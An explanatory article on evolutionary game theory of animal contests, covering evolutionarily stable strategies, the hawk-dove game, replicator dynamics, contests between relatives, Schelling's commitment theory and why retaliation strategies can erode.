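# Evolutionarily stable contest behavior and the selection of commitments to escalate

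## Limited fighting among animals and the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy

Animals of the same species often compete for something only one of them can have, such as a mate, a territory or a place in a hierarchy. A dispute of this kind between two individuals is called a contest. Evolutionary game theory studies how selection acts on behavior when the best action depends on what others do. It grew largely out of an attempt to explain how animals settle contests, and in particular why so few end in death.

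In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why fights between animals of the same species are often a "limited war" that avoids serious injury. The winner of a fight between two males gains mates, rank or territory, and so tends to leave more offspring than the loser. One would therefore expect selection to produce the deadliest weapons and the most ruthless use of them. Yet in many snake species the males wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash and push antler against antler, but do not strike an opponent that turns away and exposes its side. The Arabian oryx has long horns that point backward, and fighting males must kneel with their heads between their knees to aim the points at each other. The ethologist Eibl-Eibesfeldt (1961), in *The Fighting Behavior of Animals*, had compared such fights to tournaments.

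### The good of the species

Biologists had already explained limited fighting as a benefit to the species. Julian Huxley argued in 1956 that animals rarely use dangerous weapons on their own kind because doing so would "militate against the survival of the species." Konrad Lorenz likewise held that animals limit their aggression so as not to endanger the species (Leimar and McNamara, 2023, *Game theory in biology*).

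But this does not explain how restraint could last. In a population of snakes where every male wrestles, a male born with a readiness to bite would win his contests, father more young, and pass the readiness on. The species may be worse off, but all its members share that loss, while only the biters gain extra matings. Benefits to the group could preserve restraint only if groups of restrained animals outgrew violent groups faster than biters multiplied inside each group.

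Group selection can favor restraint. Schwartz (2000), in *Death of an Altruist*, describes a virus that scientists released in Australia to kill rabbits and that grew milder over the years. The fastest-multiplying viruses had the advantage inside any one rabbit, but they killed it, and the mosquitoes that spread the virus do not bite dead rabbits. The viruses in each rabbit therefore formed a group that died together. Snakes and deer do not live in groups that survive or die as a unit, and Maynard Smith and Price thought group selection effective only in rather special circumstances. Kinship may explain a little of the restraint, since William Hamilton had pointed out that a very aggressive animal may injure its own relatives, but it does not explain restraint between unrelated rivals. If restraint is as common as it looks, it probably has to benefit the individual that shows it.

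George Price, an American chemist turned journalist, proposed an explanation for limited fighting. He had worked on the Manhattan Project, and in 1957 he warned in *Life* that a decline in American military strength could lead to catastrophe. According to Schwartz, he also sent Senator Hubert Humphrey foreign policy ideas that he had derived from game theory. In 1968, living in London and new to biology, he sent *Nature* a manuscript called "Antlers, Intraspecific Combat, and Altruism." John Maynard Smith, who refereed it, recalled in Web of Stories' *My first encounters with game theory, courtesy of George Price* that it argued animals do not escalate because the opponent might retaliate and they might get hurt. Here and below, to escalate means to use tactics that risk serious injury to either side.

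That is close to the logic of nuclear deterrence, and Leimar and McNamara think Price took the idea from there, perhaps from the economist Thomas Schelling (1980), whose *The Strategy of Conflict* first appeared in 1960. This is plausible but not certain, because the 1973 paper cites no work on game theory and does not mention the Cold War. It is also not quite clear who introduced the game theory. Maynard Smith said in Web of Stories' *Publishing a paper with George Price* that he had introduced it and defined evolutionary stability, and that Price's manuscript had argued entirely in words. Their joint paper included a computer simulation in which restraint backed by retaliation did better than all-out attack.

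### Payoffs and the test for stability

Classical game theory works out what a rational player should do against an opponent who is also rational. The biological version doesn't assume that animals are rational. Maynard Smith told Web of Stories that an animal is "probably as thick as two planks." In this version, a strategy is a rule of behavior that an individual follows and its offspring tend to inherit.

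Payoffs are also easier to compare when the theory doesn't assume that players reason. It is hard to say how a person weighs money against a broken leg, but animal contests have a natural common scale, as Maynard Smith (1974) explained in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*. The payoff of a contest is what it contributes to the individual's reproductive success. The value of winning, V, is therefore the difference between what winners and losers can expect. If two birds dispute a territory and the loser must breed somewhere worse, V is the success a bird can expect in the disputed territory minus the success it can expect in the poorer one. The cost of serious injury, C, is measured on the same scale. If V = 4 and C = 10, we can think of a win as adding four expected offspring and a serious injury as taking away ten.

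An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is a strategy that, once nearly everyone in a population uses it, no rare alternative can invade by selection. To make this exact, write E(I, J) for the average payoff to an individual that uses strategy I against an opponent that uses J. Then I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, either

E(I, I) > E(J, I)

or

E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

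The first line applies when a mutant is rare, because its opponents then almost always use I. If J does worse than I against I, selection removes it. The second line covers ties. If J does exactly as well as I against I, selection doesn't act against it while it is rare, and its numbers can rise by chance until mutants start to meet each other. I then persists only if it does better against J than J does against itself.

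An example with two strategies, A and B, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) shows why the definition needs the clause about ties. The entries give the payoff to the strategy on the left.

| | Against A | Against B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |

In a population of A, a mutant B earns 1 where everyone else earns 2, so A is an ESS. In a population of B, a mutant A earns 1, like everyone else. Nobody gains by switching alone, so "everyone plays B" is a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in classical game theory. But it is not stable under selection, because when two A mutants meet, each earns 2, while a B that meets an A earns only 1, so A begins to spread.

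A game can have more than one ESS, in which case where the population ends up depends on where it starts. A game can also have no ESS, as in rock-paper-scissors. Maynard Smith reports a simulation of another three-strategy game in which the population cycled without settling.

### Mixed strategies and mixed populations

An animal that escalates at random in 40 percent of its contests uses a mixed strategy. A population would show the same overall behavior if 40 percent of its members always escalated and the rest never did. In both cases, an animal has a 40 percent chance of meeting an opponent that escalates, and Maynard Smith allowed that a stable population might take either form.

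Ties matter most for mixtures. If a stable mixture I contains two actions, both must do equally well against it, because otherwise the better one would become more common. Any other blend J of those two actions then does equally well too, so E(I, I) equals E(J, I), and the mixture is stable against J only if E(I, J) is larger than E(J, J).

The definition of an ESS gives a resting point but does not describe how a population gets there. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, supplied an equation of motion, now called the replicator dynamics:

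dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (Fᵢ − F̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, Fᵢ is the average payoff to that strategy in the current population, and F̄ is the average payoff across the whole population. A strategy with an above-average payoff increases its share at a rate proportional to both its current share and the difference between its payoff and the average.

For the table above, the equation is dx/dt = x²(1 − x), where x is the share of A. This is positive whenever both strategies are present, so A always takes over eventually. But A spreads very slowly at first, so a population of B could look stable for a long time. A's share grows by about 0.0001 per unit of time when A is one percent of the population, compared with 0.125 when it is half.

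Taylor and Jonker proved that, apart from some degenerate cases, a population near an ESS moves back toward it under this equation. With three or more strategies, a population can also return to a state that is not an ESS. In one of their examples, a deviant group made up of two types in the ratio 18 to 17 has a higher average payoff than the residents but still fails to invade. One type has a much higher payoff than the other, so it multiplies faster, the ratio changes, and the population spirals back to where it began. If each deviant had instead mixed the two actions 18 to 17 itself, its offspring would have inherited the ratio and kept the advantage. Stability can therefore depend on whether individuals mix strategies or only the population does. With just two strategies, the ESSs are the same as the stable resting points of the dynamics.

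### Commitment, bluff and brinkmanship

Retaliation may do the retaliator more harm than good, and then it is not obvious why anyone would retaliate or why anyone else should expect it. Deterrence theorists knew this problem well.

Schelling approached this through bargaining. His buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Saying so proves nothing. Suppose instead that the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, and shows it to the seller, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000 he would now gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he truly will refuse, and the seller can take $16,000 or nothing. This is a commitment: a disposition or arrangement that makes an individual carry out a course of action even when doing so no longer pays. (The bet works by changing what pays. Other commitments remove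 the choice altogether, as when an army burns the bridges behind it.)

In Schelling's usage, a threat is a declared commitment to respond in a way that the threatener would plainly prefer not to when the time comes. If he would want to respond that way anyway, Schelling calls the declaration a warning. A bluff is a signal of strength or resolve that the signaller would not or could not back up.

Brinkmanship means winning concessions by raising a shared risk of disaster. Schelling's example is two people in a boat. The threat "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both" is hard to believe, but if the speaker starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, the other has a reason to row. This works without anyone deciding to drown, because the risk is real and partly out of the rocker's control. Schelling therefore described the brink as a curved slope on which one may slip despite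 one's best efforts, rather than a cliff edge from which one chooses to jump.

Without such a device, a threat has no force between players who calculate if carrying it out would leave the player who made it worse off than backing down. Suppose the owner of a territory worth V = 4 threatens to fight any intruder until one of them is seriously hurt. If the two are evenly matched and C = 10, each has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, an average of −3. Retreating gives 0, so the owner would leave if attacked. The intruder can work this out in advance, so it attacks. Yet "the owner would fight, so the intruder stays away" is a Nash equilibrium, because an intruder that expects a fight does best to keep out, and the owner loses nothing by making a threat it never has to carry out. The economist Reinhard Selten ruled out such cases with a stricter requirement, subgame perfection, under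 which a strategy must be the best choice from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces Selten's interest in commitment to Schelling's book.

Animals differ from these players in that, in the theory of animal contests, "natural selection replaces reason" (Maynard Smith, 1989, *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*). An owner that has inherited a disposition to fight need not compare −3 with 0 when attacked. Selection acts on the average result of the disposition over all contests, including those in which the rival stayed away. Suppose intruders recognize such owners, and only a fraction q of them attack regardless. The owner then averages 4(1 − q) − 3q = 4 − 7q. If q is below 4/7, this is more than the 0 received by an owner that everyone attacks and that always retreats.

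But an owner that only looked committed, and ran when attacked, would do even better, averaging 4(1 − q). Schelling noticed that people can also pretend to a desire for revenge strong enough to outweigh the damage to themselves, but that the option is probably most available to "the truly revengeful." Could selection produce animals that are truly revengeful in this sense, and keep them in the population once imitators appear?

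## The hawk-dove game and the cost of injury

The simplest model of a contest has only two strategies. A Hawk always escalates and keeps fighting until its opponent retreats or one of them is seriously injured. A Dove displays, and retreats if its opponent escalates. Leimar and McNamara point out that Maynard Smith and Price's 1973 paper, which is often credited with this game, simulated a more elaborate set of five strategies. The two-strategy version is useful because we can work out exactly how many unconditional fighters selection will keep in a population.

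### The stable share of Hawks

Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) set out the payoffs in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*. Two Doves display until one gives up. Each wins half the time, so each averages V/2. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes all of V, and the Dove gets nothing. Two Hawks fight until one is badly hurt, so each has an even chance of gaining V or losing C. The table gives the payoff to the strategy on the left, with V = 4 and C = 10.

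| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −3 | V = 4 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 = 2 |

Neither strategy is stable alone. In a population of Doves, a mutant Hawk earns 4 while the Doves earn 2, so Hawks spread. In a population of Hawks, a mutant Dove never wins, but it earns 0 while the Hawks average −3, so Doves spread.

Let p be the share of Hawks, and suppose that animals meet at random. The average payoffs are then:

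Hawk: p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V

Dove: (1 − p)V/2

Subtracting the Doves' average payoff from the Hawks' gives the Hawks' advantage, (V − Cp)/2. This is positive when p, the share of Hawks, is below V/C and negative when it is above, so selection pushes p toward V/C. In the example, the share of Hawks settles at 40%. Hawks earn 0.5 more than Doves when they make up 30% of the population and 0.5 less when they make up half of it.

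We get the same number if every animal mixes, escalating with probability P = V/C. As with any mixture, a mutant that escalates with some other probability P′ does as well against the residents as they do against each other, so the mixture is stable only if residents do better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself. They do better by C(P − P′)²/2, which is positive whenever P′ differs from P, so no mutant can invade.

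If V is greater than C, the Hawks' advantage is positive whatever their share, and selection removes the Doves. Suppose that V = 12 and C = 10. Two Hawks then average 1 each, and a Dove among Hawks gets 0. Two Doves would get 6 each, but a Hawk among Doves gets 12. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each individual does better by escalating whatever the other does, though both would gain if neither did. (How large V and C are depends in turn on what an animal can still expect from the rest of its life.)

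These results assume a very large population. In the simulations of *Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies*, populations whose agents met at random settled at the predicted share of Hawks for ratios of V to C up to about 0.9. Above that, chance eliminated the few remaining Doves, and the population died out because the Hawks lost more by fighting each other than they gained.

### The price of the mixture

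If 40% of the population plays Hawk, two Hawks meet in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of contests. Each of those contests ends in a serious injury, and the other 84% end without one. Selection on individuals can therefore produce much restraint by itself.

But Hawks still lower the population's average payoff. Hawks and Doves both average 1.2 in the stable mixture, while everyone would average 2.0 in a population of Doves. The general formula for the average payoff is V/2 − Cp²/2, which is highest when there are no Hawks. A reviewer of Maynard Smith's 1982 book on the subject remarked in the London Review of Books that the species would do best if all its members were Doves, but selection cannot maintain an all-Dove population because Hawks would invade.

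More dangerous weapons make this population better off in the long run. If C doubles to 20, the stable share of Hawks falls to 20%, injuries occur in 4% of contests, and the average payoff rises to 1.6. If C falls to 5, 80% are Hawks, 64% of contests end in injury, and the average payoff is 0.4. Each injury is more harmful when C is high, but injuries become rarer by a larger factor. Just after C doubles, however, 40% of animals are still Hawks, so the average payoff drops from 1.2 to 0.4 before climbing to 1.6 as the population adjusts.

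The hawk-dove model probably doesn't fully explain a species in which nearly every individual fights by the rules. For serious injuries to occur in only 1% of contests, C would have to be ten times V. That may be true of some disputes over a scrap of food, but it is less plausible for a male deer competing for a large part of his lifetime's matings. The model also predicts that some animals will attack without restraint, or that all of them sometimes will.

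### When two populations play each other

The mixture is stable partly because all the animals draw their opponents from the same population. Suppose instead that contests arise only between members of two separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, and that behavior spreads only within each of them. If s₁ and s₂ are the shares of Hawks on the two sides, then a Hawk on the first side has an advantage of (V − Cs₂)/2, which depends only on the other side's behavior. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, give the replicator dynamics for this case:

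ds₁/dt = ½ s₁(1 − s₁)(V − Cs₂)

ds₂/dt = ½ s₂(1 − s₂)(V − Cs₁)

A share of 40% Hawks on both sides is still a resting point, but it is no longer stable. Suppose chance moves the first side to 45% and the second to 35%. Hawks on the first side now face slightly fewer Hawks than before and earn 0.25 more than the Doves on their side, while Hawks on the second side face slightly more and earn 0.25 less than their Doves. Under these equations, the gap widens until the side that started with more Hawks consists entirely of Hawks and the other entirely of Doves.

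No animal is injured in the final state. The average payoff across both sides is 2.0, the same as in a population of Doves, but one side gets 4 from every contest and the other gets 0. An animal on the losing side can't do better by escalating, because it would then average −3 per fight. The same split can arise within a single population if animals can tell which of two roles they have in a contest, such as owner or intruder.

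Oprea and colleagues tested these predictions on undergraduates in Santa Cruz, California, in eight sessions of ten or twelve students. Each game lasted 120 seconds. The students chose between two options, neutrally labeled A and B, could switch at any time, and saw a running display of their own payoff and their opponents' average choice. The researchers set V = 12 and C = 18 and added 3 to every payoff, so two Hawks got 0 each, two Doves got 9 each, and a Hawk got 15 against a Dove's 3. In ten of the games every student played against everyone else in the session, and in the other ten each played only against the other half of the session. The instructions described both arrangements, but the students never learned which one was in force.

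In the single-population games, the predicted share of Hawks was 12/18, or 67%. The students reached that share within seconds and stayed close to it. They earned 55% of what they would have earned if everyone had played Dove, almost exactly as predicted.

When the same students played in games between two groups, the share of Hawks at the end of a game was on average about 60 percentage points higher in the more hawkish group than in the other. The gap in the single-population games was 23 points, roughly what chance would produce. Earnings rose to 77% of the maximum and became much more unequal. The split was incomplete, with typically one member of the hawkish group still playing Dove and one or two in the other group still playing Hawk. Still, it's striking that half the students drifted toward an outcome in which they earned a fifth as much as the other half, though nobody had told them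 there were two groups.

One result did not fit the theory. At the start of the two-group games, Hawk play rose sharply in both groups before one began to give way. The rise was largest in the later games, when the students had already been through several splits. Oprea and colleagues tentatively suggest that the groups were engaging in brief vendettas, which losses from fighting gradually ended. If they are right, people who end up yielding may first escalate along with their opponents.

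Most real populations are neither completely mixed nor completely separate. *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games* (Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2016) gives the example of traders who bargain partly within their own village and partly with visitors. The model assumes that a trader behaves the same way toward both. The mixture survives as long as fewer than half of all encounters are with the other group. A complete split requires the share of outside encounters to exceed the larger of V/C and 1 − V/C, which is 60% in the running example. Between these limits, one group is uniform and the other is mixed.

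Their own laboratory experiment broadly agreed with this, although the mixed populations had fewer Hawks than predicted, and the point at which the groups split varied from session to session. *Perturbed best response dynamics in a hawk dove game* (Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez, 2017) found that some noise in people's choices accounts for both the shortage of Hawks and the splits that do not reach the extremes.

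### Contests between relatives

Hawks also do worse if they meet other hawks more often than by chance. Baker, Dall and Rankin (2012), in *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict*, define relatedness, r, so that an animal's opponent has the same strategy as itself with probability r and is otherwise a random member of the population. Kinship is the usual reason that animals with the same strategy meet more often, because relatives share genes and often live near each other. But William Hamilton noted, in a passage quoted by Skyrms (2002) in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”*, that the result is the same whatever the reason.

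Suppose first that every animal is born either a Hawk or a Dove. The average payoffs become:

Hawk: r(V − C)/2 + (1 − r)[p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V]

Dove: rV/2 + (1 − r)(1 − p)V/2

These are equal when p = V/C − r/(1 − r). The share of Hawks therefore falls as relatedness rises, and reaches zero at r = V/(V + C). With V = 4 and C = 10, that threshold is 4/14, or about 0.29. Full siblings have a relatedness of 0.5, so in this model they should never escalate against each other.

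If each animal instead inherits a probability of escalating, the answer is different. Alan Grafen showed in 1979 that the two cases need separate treatment, and W. G. S. Hines and Maynard Smith worked out the general theory in the same year. Bergstrom (2000), in *Evolution of Behavior in Family Games*, explains their results. Write E(x, y) for the payoff to an animal that escalates with probability x against one that escalates with probability y. A rare mutant x in a population of y then earns

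rE(x, x) + (1 − r)E(x, y)

because a fraction r of its opponents are mutants like itself. Hines and Maynard Smith called this personal fitness. For the hawk-dove game, no small change in x pays when the whole population escalates with probability (V/C)(1 − r)/(1 + r). This falls to zero only when r = 1, that is, when every opponent is a copy. Baker and colleagues give the same two limits for the disappearance of Hawks, V/(V + C) for fixed types and 1 for mixed strategies.

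The difference is large for close relatives, as the running example shows.

| Opponents | r | Share of Hawks, fixed types | Chance of escalating, mixed strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| Cousins | 1/8 | 26% | 31% |
| Half-siblings | 1/4 | 7% | 24% |
| Full siblings | 1/2 | 0% | 13% |

When all contests are between full siblings, a little aggression can spread through a population that never escalates, but outright Hawks cannot. A mutant born a Hawk meets another Hawk half the time, and it loses more from injuries than it gains from Doves. If a mutant escalates in only 10% of its contests, half its opponents still carry the same mutation, but they too escalate only 10% of the time, so it rarely ends up in a fight. For a mutant that escalates with probability x, the gain is proportional to x and the loss to x², so the gain is always larger when x is small enough.

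A popular shortcut for games between relatives is to add r times the relative's payoff to the animal's own and find the ESS of the resulting game. In the hawk-dove game this always gives a Hawk frequency of (V/C)(1 − r)/(1 + r). Grafen, quoted by Bergstrom, found that for mixed strategies the shortcut "amazingly happens to give the correct answer." For fixed types it is wrong, and would put the share of Hawks among half-siblings at 24% instead of 7%. The shortcut accounts for how an animal's behavior affects its relative, but leaves out that the relative is also more likely to behave the same way.

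Skyrms illustrates this error with a prisoner's dilemma between clones, in which two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 2 each. Clones always meet their own type, so cooperation must win. But the shortcut predicts a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors, because it includes encounters between the two types that never happen.

Hawks lower the population's average payoff less when contestants are related, under either form of inheritance. Among half-siblings, the average payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.9 with fixed types and to about 1.7 with mixed strategies. This seems to be a general result. According to *Comparative statics of games between relatives* (2006), greater relatedness can only raise the payoff of two interacting individuals if their strategies are evolutionarily stable.

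### Hawk-Dove and Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. From best to worst, the outcomes for each driver are going straight while the other swerves, both swerving, swerving alone, and crashing. The hawk-dove payoffs have the same order when V is below C, as in the example payoffs of 4, 2, 0 and −3. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* treats the two games as mathematically equivalent.

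Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the third, each driver goes straight with probability V/C. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2021), in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, note that all three pass game theorists' usual tests for discarding implausible equilibria, so the drivers cannot work out which one to expect by reasoning alone. Selection, however, leads to the mixed equilibrium when both drivers come from the same population, and to one of the unequal equilibria when they come from two separate populations.

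The mixed equilibrium is also harder to justify for players who reason. If the other driver goes straight 40% of the time, I do equally well whatever I do, so I have no particular reason to go straight 40% of the time myself. My 40% is just the figure that leaves the other driver indifferent. Oddly, if only the other driver's V doubles, to 8, that driver still goes straight 40% of the time in the new mixed equilibrium, while I now do so 80% of the time, although my own payoffs have not changed.

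Selection doesn't require such reasoning, because each animal can be a Hawk or a Dove while the proportions adjust. The students in Santa Cruz seem to have behaved similarly. The share of Hawks in the population held steady at two-thirds, but most students appear to have stuck mainly to one option.

People usually have to judge what others will do from a handful of cases, and this can undo a split in which one population plays Hawk and the other plays Dove. Arigapudi and colleagues consider buyers and sellers who bargain over houses. Suppose that V = 8 and C = 10, and that nearly all buyers insist on a good price while nearly all sellers give way. A new seller who looks at four past buyers and happens to see one who gave way will conclude that only 75% of buyers insist. That is below V/C = 80%, so insisting looks worthwhile. A new buyer who looks at a single past seller and happens to see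 one who insisted will decide to give way. If more than a third of newcomers on each side look at one case and the rest look at four, these mistakes reinforce each other faster than they die out, and the split breaks down.

Arigapudi and colleagues prove that under such conditions the two populations reach a costly mixture from almost any starting point. If everyone observes the same number of opponents, and that number is at least two, the populations still split. The Santa Cruz experiment could not have shown the unraveling because its display gave the students the exact average of their opponents' choices. Arigapudi and colleagues may be right that small samples help explain why real bargaining fails so often, but nobody had yet run the experiment they propose, in which each player sees only their own opponent's behavior.

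Reasoning players can also try to change what the other expects. A driver who visibly commits to going straight, like Schelling's buyer with his bet, makes swerving the other driver's best choice and gets 4 instead of the 1.2 expected in the mixed equilibrium. If both commit before learning that the other has, they crash. A Hawk in the evolutionary model is just as committed, but it gains nothing from being known as a Hawk, because a Dove learns what it is facing only when the attack begins, and another Hawk does not retreat even then.

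## Retaliation as a strategy and why its threat can erode

An animal that fights only when attacked could avoid most injuries and still make attacking it unprofitable. In their 1973 paper, Maynard Smith and Price used a computer simulation to test whether selection on individuals could favor such an animal even in theory.

### The 1973 simulation

In the simulation, two equally strong animals take turns. On each turn an animal can use conventional tactics, such as wrestling, or dangerous ones, such as biting, or it can retreat and end the contest. Each dangerous move has a 0.10 chance of seriously injuring the opponent, and a seriously injured animal always retreats. There are five strategies:

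- A Mouse uses only conventional tactics and retreats as soon as its opponent makes a dangerous move. It is the Dove under another name.
- A Hawk makes only dangerous moves, and stops only when it is seriously injured or its opponent retreats.
- A Bully attacks an opponent that behaves conventionally. If the opponent attacks, the Bully switches to conventional tactics, and if the opponent attacks again, it retreats.
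- A Retaliator uses conventional tactics but answers every dangerous move with one of its own.
- A Prober-Retaliator behaves like a Retaliator, except that on 5% of the turns when a Retaliator would act conventionally, it makes an unprovoked dangerous move, or probe. If the opponent hits back, it returns to conventional tactics. If not, it keeps attacking.

Real animals can also vary how hard they fight, but Maynard Smith and Price thought the sharp line between two kinds of tactics was realistic. It is probably easier for genes to program a snake never to use its fangs than to limit how hard it bites. They compared this line to the ones between fair and foul blows in boxing and between conventional and nuclear weapons in war.

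The winner of a contest gets 60 points, and a seriously injured animal loses 100. An animal loses 2 points each time its opponent makes a dangerous move that doesn't seriously injure it. Each animal that escapes serious injury also gets points for the time and energy it saves, from 20 for a very short contest down to 0 for one of maximum length. Maynard Smith and Price ran 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings. The table gives the average payoff to the strategy on the left.

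| | Hawk | Mouse | Retaliator | Prober-Retaliator | Bully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −19.5 | 80.0 | −18.1 | −18.9 | 74.6 |
| Mouse | 19.5 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 17.2 | 19.5 |
| Retaliator | −22.3 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 23.1 | 57.1 |
| Prober-Retaliator | −20.1 | 56.7 | 26.9 | 21.9 | 59.4 |
| Bully | 4.9 | 80.0 | 11.9 | 11.2 | 41.5 |

To check whether a strategy is stable, we read down its column, which shows what each type earns when nearly all its opponents use that strategy. In a population of Hawks, a Hawk averages −19.5, while a Mouse averages 19.5 because it gives up the prize but gets almost all the points for a short contest. Mice spread, so Hawk is not stable. (If retreating is the best reply to a Hawk, an animal may also benefit from looking like one.) Mouse is not stable because a Hawk or a Bully would earn 80.0 in a population of Mice.

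In a population of Retaliators, a Retaliator earns 29.0. A Hawk averages −18.1, almost as bad as its result against another Hawk. Bullies get 11.9 and Prober-Retaliators 26.9. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that Retaliator is stable, because none of the other types earns more than 29.0, although a Mouse earns the same. They gave two reasons why limited fighting pays: retaliation makes Hawks less successful, and an animal that retreats unhurt may still mate later. (Leimar and McNamara now consider these future prospects the more important of the two, and the 1973 paper itself noted that Hawk becomes stable if retreating costs as much as a serious injury.)

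But the tie with Mouse means that Retaliator doesn't quite meet the definition of an ESS, because Retaliators do no better against Mice than Mice do against each other (both earn 29.0).

### A second stable state

According to Maynard Smith and Parker, Gale and Eaves pointed out another problem in 1975, which is that a mixture of Hawks and Bullies is also stable. Reading one column at a time doesn't reveal this, because neither strategy is stable alone.

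The 1973 payoffs support them. In a population of 58% Hawks and 42% Bullies, both types average about 20.4. A Mouse would get 19.5, a Prober-Retaliator 13.6 and a Retaliator 11.4, so none of them can invade. A third of all contests in this population are between two Hawks, and each of those ends in a serious injury. So with the same weapons and prizes, a population can be stable whether its members mostly fight by the rules or often break them. Maynard Smith and Parker thought the outcome in a given species would depend on how its ancestors behaved.

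Retaliators do badly in this mixture partly because they let the opponent strike first. They average 57.1 against Bullies, while Hawks average 74.6. If striking first brings no advantage, it is less clear that Retaliators do badly. With V = 4 and C = 10, Hawks and Bullies each earn an average of 1.2 in a mixture of 40% Hawks and 60% Bullies. A Retaliator also earns 1.2, because it loses an average of 3 against Hawks and wins 4 from Bullies, which run away when it hits back. Retaliators could slowly spread, because they do much better against each other than Hawks or Bullies do against them.

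Zeeman's *Population Dynamics from Game Theory* (1980) summarizes how such small differences affect the replicator dynamics in a four-strategy version of the game. Retaliator attracts nearby populations only weakly because the game is not structurally stable, meaning that tiny changes in the payoffs can change the whole pattern of evolution. When Zeeman adjusted the game so that tiny changes no longer had this effect, Retaliator became a proper attractor, but a mixture of Hawks and Bullies became a second one. Zeeman called this surprising and thought it might bear on the evolution of pecking orders. He published the full analysis in 1981.

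### How the threat erodes

The tie between Retaliators and Doves can eliminate retaliation entirely, as a game with just three strategies shows. The table again uses V = 4 and C = 10.

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove | Against a Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 4 | −3 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Retaliator | −3 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose a population consists almost entirely of Retaliators. Nobody attacks, so a mutant Dove behaves just like a Retaliator and earns the same payoff of 2. Selection therefore does not affect the share of Doves, which can drift upward by chance.

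If d is the share of Doves, a rare Hawk earns 4d − 3(1 − d) = 7d − 3. Everyone else earns 2, so the Hawk does better once d exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. In general, Hawks invade when the share of Doves exceeds C/(V + C). If C doubles to 20, the threshold rises to 83%, so when weapons are more dangerous, Doves can drift to a larger share before Hawks invade.

As Hawks spread, Retaliators disappear faster than Doves because they fight the Hawks, while Doves run away. The population ends up with 40% Hawks and 60% Doves, both earning 1.2 on average. A Retaliator that reappeared would average −3 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.6 = 0, so retaliation cannot return.

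Retaliation poses the problem of credible threats in another form. Once a Hawk has attacked, hitting back yields −3 on average and retreating yields 0. A Retaliator hits back anyway because it has inherited the disposition to do so. If a share h of its opponents are Hawks, its average payoff is therefore 3h lower than a Dove's. At 1% Hawks the difference is only 0.03 per contest, so the disposition can last a long time if attacks are rare, but not if they are common.

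The Retaliator also gets nothing in return for this loss. In this game, a Hawk cannot tell a Retaliator from a Dove until it has attacked, so being a Retaliator does not deter attacks. A committed owner, by contrast, can gain if intruders recognize its commitment and stay away. Retaliators make Hawks rare in the population, but Doves benefit from this just as much without fighting.

Even Hawk invasions that fail make the population easier to invade later. Suppose a population is half Doves and half Retaliators, and Hawks arrive from elsewhere until they make up 5% of it. Under the replicator dynamics these Hawks die out, but by then Doves have risen from 50% to about 53%. After three more such invasions, Doves reach about 65%. The fifth invasion succeeds, and Retaliators disappear. This process does not depend on random drift, which changes the composition of a large population only slowly.

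### When testing protects retaliation

One reply is that real threats rarely go untested for long, because animals probe each other or make mistakes, and those that cannot defend themselves suffer for it. Maynard Smith and Price seem to have had a similar idea. Cattle have dangerous horns and charge clumsily, so they mostly settle disputes by stomping, pawing and bellowing. But Maynard Smith and Price argued that purely symbolic fighting could not be stable unless something reduced the reproductive success of mutants that did not respond to the symbols.

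Whether testing favors retaliation depends on what the attacker does when its opponent hits back. In the 1973 table, a Retaliator does 37.6 points better than a Mouse against a Bully and 5.9 points better against a Prober-Retaliator. Both of these opponents back down or return to conventional tactics when they meet resistance. Against a Hawk, which keeps escalating, the Retaliator does 41.8 points worse than a Mouse. So selection favors Retaliator over Mouse if there are slightly more Bullies than Hawks, or at least seven Prober-Retaliators for every Hawk.

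The table also shows which strategies would invade first if Mice became more common by drift in a population of Retaliators. Prober-Retaliators do better than Retaliators once Mice exceed 7%, a figure Maynard Smith and Price also gave. By the same calculation, the threshold is 25% for Bullies and 48% for Hawks. If mutation or migration keeps supplying a few Prober-Retaliators, they should therefore spread and reduce the share of Mice long before Hawks can invade. In the game with three strategies, which has no Prober-Retaliators or Bullies, nothing stops Doves from becoming common enough for Hawks to invade.

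Probing might also persist without drift. Maynard Smith and Price noted that a real population contains young, old, sick and injured animals that play Mouse because they are too weak to do anything else. Selection cannot remove them by removing a gene. Suppose they always make up 10% of the population and everyone else is a Prober-Retaliator. The Prober-Retaliators then average 25.4. A Retaliator would get 23.7, a healthy animal that played Mouse 18.4, a Bully 18.1 and a Hawk −9.0. Probing is stable in this case, and it keeps the readiness to retaliate under selection. But Prober-Retaliators do worse against each other than Retaliators do, averaging 21.9 rather than 29.0.

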